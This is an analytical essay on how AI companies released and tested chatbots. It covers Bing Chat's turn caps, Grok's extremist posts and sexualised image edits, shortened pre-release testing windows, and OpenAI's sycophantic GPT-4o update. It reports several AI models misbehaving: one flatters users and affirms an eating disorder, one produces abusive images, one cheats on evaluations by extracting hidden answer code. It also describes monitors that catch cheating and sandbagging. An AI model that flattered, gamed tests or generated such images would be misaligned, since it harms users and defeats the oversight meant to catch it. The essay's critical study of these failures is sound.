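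Microsoft again cited usage data for the first increase. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the company's statement that six turns would cover the "natural daily use" of the vast majority of users. Microsoft did not announce the step to eight turns, which Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* inferred from users' reports. Neowin also reported that on March 7 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, confirmed the new daily limit of 120 and wrote, "Seems to be holding up fine, hope to increase again soon". A day later the vice president Yusuf Mehdi announced ten turns per session, citing "steady progress with quality of experience" (Digital Trends, 2023). Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* notes that Mehdi gave no specifics.

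None of these remarks contains a failure rate or a condition for the next increase. Microsoft also had little evidence from the eight-turn limit, which had been in place for only days when the company raised it to ten. During those days, a technical fault had briefly cut the limit back to six.

The increase to 15 turns, reported in Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, deserved the most care because Microsoft had said that conversations started to go wrong at 15 questions. That same week, Microsoft opened Bing Chat to everyone. It also confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, throughout the five-week preview (Fortune (2023)). Letting in more people and allowing longer conversations at the same time makes it harder to tell which change caused a new problem. Microsoft then raised the limit to 20 turns by the end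 of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023), and to 30 on June 1, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

### What the turn cap fixed

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a user provokes it for an hour and it starts to answer in kind, its later replies build on that hostile exchange. When a session reached the five-turn cap, Bing Chat made the user start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text. The cap therefore prevented the long conversations that set off the failure. It did not change the model's underlying tendency to answer hostility in kind, and a determined user could still try to provoke it within the five turns.

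The daily cap did much less, because a daily cap can't stop a single conversation from running too long. Fifty turns a day was enough for ten full-length conversations, and so was 300 turns a day once the session limit was 30.

Engineers had to change the model or its instructions to fix the tendency itself. In an April document on responsible AI in Bing, Microsoft (2023) describes a "metaprompt", a set of standing instructions that steers the system's behaviour. The company also began testing a choice of tones, from short and precise to long and chatty, around the time of the first increase (Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*). Later that year, Digital Trends judged Bing Chat much improved since its release.

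The best case for Microsoft is that the cap kept most people away from the failure while its engineers worked on it, and that each increase tested slightly longer conversations than the last. That is a sensible use of a cap, but Microsoft could have made it a real release gate by measuring how often the chatbot turned hostile at the sixth, seventh and eighth turns, and raising the limit only while that rate stayed below a stated figure. It had plenty of data to do this, and the failure was common enough for journalists to find within days, unlike the very rare harms that a small trial can't rule out under the 3/*n* rule. Microsoft may have tracked such a rate internally, but users can't tell from its public statements.

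### The test in India and the joint safety board

A user in India had complained about the chatbot's behaviour in November 2022, more than two months before the launch. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had been testing the chatbot there under the name "Sidney", and that the complaints already described similar problems. Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, and that its tests in India had helped inform the new Bing. Semafor criticised the company for not initially disclosing the tests or what it had learned from them.

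This weakens Scott's defence. A limited live test apparently revealed the problem, even if a laboratory could not have, and Microsoft still launched without a cap.

A second dispute about India concerns who had approved a test of GPT-4. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft says that a model crossing any of the capability thresholds the two companies defined needed a review before its first release or its use in another product, and that GPT-4 went through this process. But the journalist Keach Hagey writes in a book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft launched an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, the first use of the model outside OpenAI's controlled environment (Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025)).

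OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when an employee told one of the independent directors about it after a board meeting, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, summarised in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test.

Microsoft at first denied the test had taken place, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and the press covered the story. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, described these events in a letter to Altman. They asked OpenAI to list every time a product had bypassed its safety procedures, and to provide a chart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto.

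Microsoft's statement and Hagey's account can both be true. The board may have missed the smaller test but reviewed GPT-4 before the wide launch. The November 2022 complaint may also have been about a different model, if Microsoft's description of Sydney is accurate. But the board was supposed to review a model before its first release, and a test on members of the public seems to count as one. The two companies had put this requirement in writing and made the board responsible for it, and one of them went ahead without the board's approval.

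### Grok's posts and the release of Grok 4

Grok answers questions in an app and through a public account on X, Musk's social network. On July 8, 2025, the account praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and stopped Grok from replying in text on X.

xAI apologised on July 12 and blamed an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself. The update, which was live for 16 hours, brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was replying to and another not to worry about offending "politically correct" people. As a result, Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. xAI removed the old code and published the new instructions.

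If that explanation is right, the fix addressed the cause, and switching off the replies gave engineers time to find it. The failure was still avoidable. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The company promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two months later, either reviewers had approved the old instructions or the update had bypassed review.

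xAI presented its next model, Grok 4, on the evening of July 9, the day after the posts and three days before it explained them. It published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, on August 20, six weeks after the release. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay in public. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but customers had to take that on trust until the card appeared.

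xAI also had to change Grok 4's instructions within a week of its launch. When users asked for the model's surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the MechaHitler episode and answered "Hitler". When they asked for its opinion on a disputed subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's views.

### Three million images in 11 days

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly below the original photograph.

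The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted between December 29 and January 8. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women, over nine days, and arrived at 1.8 million. The campaign group did not look at users' requests, so its figure includes images of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. If only one in ten of the sexualised images showed a real person, Grok would still have posted about 300,000 of those in 11 days.

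X introduced its restrictions in stages:

- On January 9 it limited image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers. Everyone else could still use the separate Grok app and website.
- On January 14 it said it had blocked Grok's account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users as well.
- It announced a restriction by place on the same day. In countries where such images are illegal, users of Grok on X could no longer generate pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear.

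X argued that the subscriber rule would help hold abusers accountable, presumably because payment makes an account easier to trace. The British prime minister's office called the rule insulting to victims and said it had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

### Caps that buy time and caps that only cut volume

The number of harmful results is the number of requests multiplied by the share that succeed. Bing Chat's session cap lowered the share, because hostile replies were more likely late in a conversation. The subscriber rule on X lowered only the number of requests, because a paying user could still get the same picture. Grok's three million sexualised images in 11 days averaged about 273,000 a day. If the rule had removed 90% of the requests and changed nothing else, about 27,000 a day would have remained.

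A cap can still be worthwhile while a company learns something it needs to know. In February 2023 Microsoft did not know how to keep long conversations stable, and limiting their length gave it time to work on that. xAI had much less to learn, because it could see what users were asking for and a remedy was already known. OpenAI had rejected uploads of realistic faces during DALL·E 2's preview in 2022.

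In xAI's defence, a reliable filter takes time to build, and the company announced one five days after the subscriber rule. Reducing the volume in the meantime was better than doing nothing. But xAI could have switched off image editing for everyone during those five days, as it had done with Grok's text replies in July. Users would have been without a popular feature for less than a week.

### Regulators and Musk's defence

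Governments acted between the first restriction and the second. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11, and both restored access within weeks, after the company gave assurances. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. California's attorney general announced another on January 14, the day X extended its restrictions to paying users. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The order of events suggests that outside pressure did more than any measurement by xAI to prompt the second set of limits, although the company may already have been building the filter.

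Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also denied knowing of any naked images of minors made by Grok. His denial does not contradict the campaign group's estimate, which also counted images of children in swimwear and underwear. In a deposition made public in February 2026, Musk claimed that Grok had a better safety record than ChatGPT, citing lawsuits that linked ChatGPT to suicides (OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026)). In April, he presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety when he testified against OpenAI in court (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)).

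Reuters tested the new limits in January 2026. Its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. The tests were small and the reporters chose the requests, so the drop from 82% to 67% may mean little. Reuters also found that Grok's public account, which X had restricted, was no longer producing such images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them for people who asked in private.

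## From GPT-4 to the models of 2026: testing time cut to meet launch dates

Microsoft and xAI learned about their chatbots' worst failures from the public. Developers run pre-deployment tests to find such failures first, but this takes time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual comparison for testing time. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, the Financial Times later reported that testers had about six months with the model, and a person familiar with the work said testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Neither the abilities nor the reason for the delay is public, but if the same tests had lasted only a week or two, they would have ended before anyone found those abilities.

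### GPT-4o: one week of tests and a party

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety policy that calls for tests of catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In July, the Washington Post cited three people who said that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the tests took one week.

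A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed them in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, that it would have little time. In April the team and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners, said it had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work, and promised more time in future.

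The fallback is the strongest part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI had fixed the launch date but not the model, so a bad test result could still have changed the release. The plan would have worked much less well if the result had been ambiguous and needed another two weeks of testing to settle. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were objecting to the procedure, not to a known danger.

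GPT-4o also had more than a week of testing in total. Outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, began working on successive versions in early March, about ten weeks before launch, according to the system card cited in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. They continued until late June. Anything they found in the last six weeks could have led to a fix or a rollback, but came too late to affect the launch.

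### o3: days for some testers, weeks for others

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person involved with o3, a reasoning model then about to launch, told the newspaper that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

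The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays two more complaints from the same report. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, which can include fine-tuning a model to see how dangerous an expert could make it, but had done this only with older, less capable models. It had also tested checkpoints, snapshots of a model still in development, instead of the version customers would get. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that automation had made testing faster, and that no standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

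Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summed up the change as months cut to days, which was too strong for at least one group. In the system card for o3, published five days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI (2025) said that METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced models could cause catastrophes, worked for 15 days. METR itself wrote "three weeks", which matches if OpenAI counted working days. The card partly supports the critics on checkpoints, because METR's results came from early checkpoints, although outside assessors received both these and the launch candidates.

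### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a safety report three weeks late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish a safety report with every major release that advanced the state of the art, and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming.

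Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared three weeks after the launch and ran to six pages. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, pointed out that it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports his view that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have decided to wait until the model left its "preview" stage to publish the results. Google said it was inaccurate to suggest it had broken its promises, and published a longer report in late June.

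A late report does not prove that the tests were late. But if Bankston's second explanation is right, that would also be a misuse of staged release, because the public would already be using the model while the company used the word "preview" to justify not showing its evidence. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that in August, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, and to publish exact testing timelines. Google then confirmed that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had declined to say in April. Google has since published more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to November 18, 2025, the day that model came out.

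### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

Gemini 3 Pro put pressure on OpenAI in turn. On December 1, 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, moving employees to work on ChatGPT and delaying work on AI agents and advertising (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025)). He also wrote that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests (Fortune, 2025). The Verge's sources said OpenAI had planned to release this model, GPT-5.2, later in December but moved it up to December 9, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025). OpenAI released it on December 11.

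OpenAI executives told reporters it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, since they had worked on it for "many months" (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025).

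A company can spend many months on a model and still decide to ship it a week or two early. Simo's denial contradicts The Verge's sources about the date. No public document settles the matter, though the promise in the memo makes the sources' account plausible. Nobody has shown that OpenAI dropped a safety test to make the date. Some employees reportedly wanted to postpone the release, but IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* says they wanted time to develop the model further and does not mention safety. Early customers such as Shopify and Zoom had used GPT-5.2 for several weeks by the release, which suggests the model was not rushed, but such customers mostly find out whether a model is useful rather than whether it is safe.

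### The published testing windows

Some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026 that they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single access point with other testers, and its usage limits ruled out large evaluations. Tests had also become more expensive because harder tasks use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a tougher hacking test built on unpublished security flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have been bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

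System cards and evaluators' reports give some exact figures. miclchen collected most of the figures below with an AI model's help and then spot-checked them. The entries for o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match other documents.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch |
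| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 10 weeks before launch, on changing versions |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
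| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had three times as long to test GPT-5 as it had to test GPT-4.5 six months earlier, so testing time did not shrink steadily. But from late 2024 on, none of these testers reported more than three weeks of work. Under the European Commission's code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most test methods. GPT-5 came closest to that standard, since METR first got access exactly four weeks before the launch.

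The figures are also a poor sample. Many models had outside tests of undisclosed length, and a developer that allowed no outside tests does not appear in the table. Google's only entry in miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. Much of the public information comes from METR. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations that METR carried out in partnership with a developer, all of them on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The list has no report on GPT-5.2, the model whose date is in dispute. Companies that disclose testing times are therefore easier to criticise than companies that don't, and the industry's typical testing window could be shorter than the table suggests.

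The rows also measure different things, such as time since testers were recruited, time with access to the model, and time spent actively testing. A week of METR's software tests is hard to compare with months of open-ended probing of GPT-4 by experts. None of the figures includes the developer's own testing, which may have lasted much longer.

### What testers lose when time is short

According to its log, METR received one version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14, ten days after first getting access and two days after hearing about the bug.

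**Drawing out hidden abilities.** A model's first score on a test is only a minimum. The model may do much better with other software tools, more attempts or fine-tuning, so testers have to try these too. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, METR describes trying OpenAI's own coding tools as well as its usual set-up, though it did not complete an exact comparison. It allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. One part of the analysis covered 385 attempts, which would use 12.3 billion tokens if each used its full allowance. If the attempts shared a limit of, say, a million tokens a minute, that would take eight and a half days, longer than several of the testing windows in the table. METR had to allow more than 5 million tokens per attempt to find that the model gained little beyond that point.

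A developer may still be changing a model while outsiders test it. METR spent its seven days of GPT-4.5 testing on an earlier checkpoint, and the UK institute tested o3 with an early version of its safeguards. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the finished models. If so, the results mostly carry over, but testers can't confirm this without rerunning at least some tests on the finished model.

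**Repeating surprising results.** METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It believes that the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester with more time could reword the tasks, close the loopholes and test again. METR doesn't say how long it had, or blame a deadline. It relied partly on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude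 that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave no formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 because it expected the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

METR finished testing o1-preview three days before the model launched. It sent OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. If any of these tests had revealed a serious flaw, OpenAI would have needed more than six days to change the model, check that the change had not broken something else, and return it to testers whose first round had taken a week or more. The company's realistic choices would have been to launch with the flaw, switch off the affected feature, fall back on an older model, or delay the launch.

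A limited release can ease the last problem. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, the day OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners. OpenAI planned to make the model generally available in "the coming weeks" (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026), which left some time for the findings to affect the wider release.

### Whether automation makes up for lost time

Good evidence supports OpenAI's claim that automation speeds up testing. To find cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had another AI model read all 385 attempts. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of those. Reviewing 27 records instead of 385 saves days. The same monitor had caught 95% of known cases of cheating by other models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also credits AI review of GPT-5's reasoning with detecting many cases of cheating and helping to establish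 that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Automation saves less time when testers do not already know what to look for. METR ran a similar monitor to look for signs that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was deliberately doing badly. It flagged seven attempts, all false alarms, and in an earlier trial it had missed 21% of artificial examples. Someone also has to invent a test before a machine can repeat it, which was Apollo's difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. Other delays have nothing to do with computing. On November 5, METR sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained and used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the most important answers came back on November 10. Those five days were half the time between METR's first access and its draft.

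Testing earlier versions makes sense when a new model differs only slightly from the last. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and METR could build on the conclusions of its longer GPT-5 evaluation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) likewise suggests that basic access might be enough for minor updates, with deeper access for models that make a large jump. But a developer needs test results to know whether an update is minor. A small update can also go wrong, as OpenAI found with a later version of GPT-4o.

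A stronger argument for early testing is that some harm can happen before any launch. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable model with bad aims would cause harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. The final version still needs to be checked, even when testing starts early. Early tests can shorten the last round if the developer tells testers what has changed since and is willing to move the launch date when its results differ from the earlier ones.

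### Testers depend on the developer's goodwill

Outside testers are in a weak position to demand more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought the short windows, limited access and expensive tests all followed from this. Developers also have reasons to keep windows short. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer evaluation takes up staff time and can interfere with the release schedule, and that deeper access raises the risk of leaks. They think companies can manage these problems with safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person.

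METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on companies for access and free use of their models. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it understood that they would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions at their request. OpenAI could still have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to place outside evaluators inside the company. This gives the evaluators more time with a model but still depends on the company's consent.

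## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts overruled

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people even when this was bad for them. OpenAI had run several kinds of test and tried the update on a small number of users. Some of its expert testers had noticed that something was wrong, but the company released the update because the trial users liked it. More testing time would therefore probably not have stopped the release.

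OpenAI explained the decision in unusual detail, first in a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025) found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, added an inside view from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

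### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", and users soon began posting examples of absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg with the example.

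Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, Fortune reported.

OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, but the version it restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a late-March update, known internally as GG, because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had already complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI's postmortem described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", which was true only in comparison with the withdrawn update.

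### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of ideal answers and then using reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included newer data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

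OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences long before this update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes how ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. According to the report, some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI therefore had reason to know before April that a model could become much more popular without becoming much more capable.

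### What the deciders saw

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, later called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had doubts about HH. One member said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

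| Check | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, chat and personality | Generally good | Supported release |
| Safety tests | Among the best of the candidates | Could block a launch, but mostly covered misuse by malicious users |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Users liked it and returned more often | The main reason for release |
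| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it felt "slightly off" | Advice only |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between good quantitative results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It relied on the results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the people who approved the release knew about it, they overruled a much clearer warning than the one OpenAI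 described.

OpenAI's choice is easier to defend if the warning was vague. Experts who study a chatbot's tone all day will dislike something about many updates, and a company that stopped for every such complaint would release very little. The preferences of a large group of users also look more objective than the impressions of a few colleagues. But needlessly delaying a personality update for a week would have done OpenAI little harm, while releasing a bad one exposed hundreds of millions of people to it.

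Instead of simply trusting or ignoring the testers, the people deciding on the release could have turned the complaint into a test. Engineers could have written a few hundred messages in which a user proposes a bad plan or fishes for praise, given them to both the old and new versions, and counted the flattering replies. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users, and Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. A rule that an expert's objection delays a release until somebody has run such a test would have given the testers some power without a permanent veto.

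Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame a deadline or a rival's launch for the timing of the April update. Test results did decide the release, but OpenAI gave the most weight to those that measured popularity.

### Why users' approval can't reveal flattery

An A/B test that measures user approval can reveal faults that users dislike, such as slow or wrong answers. Flattery raises approval, so it appears as an improvement in the same test.

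In an invented example, 5% of conversations are about a user's bad plan. The old model points out the flaws, and 40% of those users give it a thumbs-up. The new model praises the plan, and 80% do. In the other 95% of conversations, both models get a thumbs-up 60% of the time. The company sees overall approval rise from 59% to 61%, and the whole increase comes from the conversations where the new model did harm. A larger trial can catch a rare failure that a small one missed, but here it would only make the company more certain that approval had risen.

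The April test was also weak because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data both to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on measures of approval whether or not its answers are better, so the test was a poor check on the part of the training that had gone wrong.

The other main measure, how often users came back, can mislead in the same way. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it. In late 2024 researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but a company should not treat a rise in daily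 use as evidence that its users are doing well.

Averages also give little weight to the few people at greatest risk. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about seven people in a trial of 10,000. The worst cases also took time to develop. OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

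The public noticed the flattery within a day or two, probably in part because they were reading other people's conversations. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may well press the thumbs-up button, but a stranger who reads the same exchange on social media can see that the plan is terrible. Once users had heard of the fault, they also tried to provoke it. Before launch, OpenAI could have asked people to judge conversations that were not their own and invited volunteers to look for faults.

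### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In the longer postmortem OpenAI promised six changes:

- It would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds to block a launch, even if the evidence was subjective and the A/B results were good.
- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
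- It would improve its automated tests and A/B experiments.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Later models improved. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and outside researchers supported this. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the charity Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said that a further change in October cut the rate of answers that broke its mental health guidelines by 65%, and that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. According to Fortune (2026),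 GPT-5.2 had additional safeguards to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of attachment some users had formed to GPT-4o.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promises about procedure. Companies rarely announce decisions not to release something, so a launch blocked over a model's personality could easily stay secret. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only in "some cases", so a release without one would not break the promise. The clearest sign of change was a 2026 alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra. The rehearsals with old ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI described the same year also don't depend on whether users enjoyed the answers.

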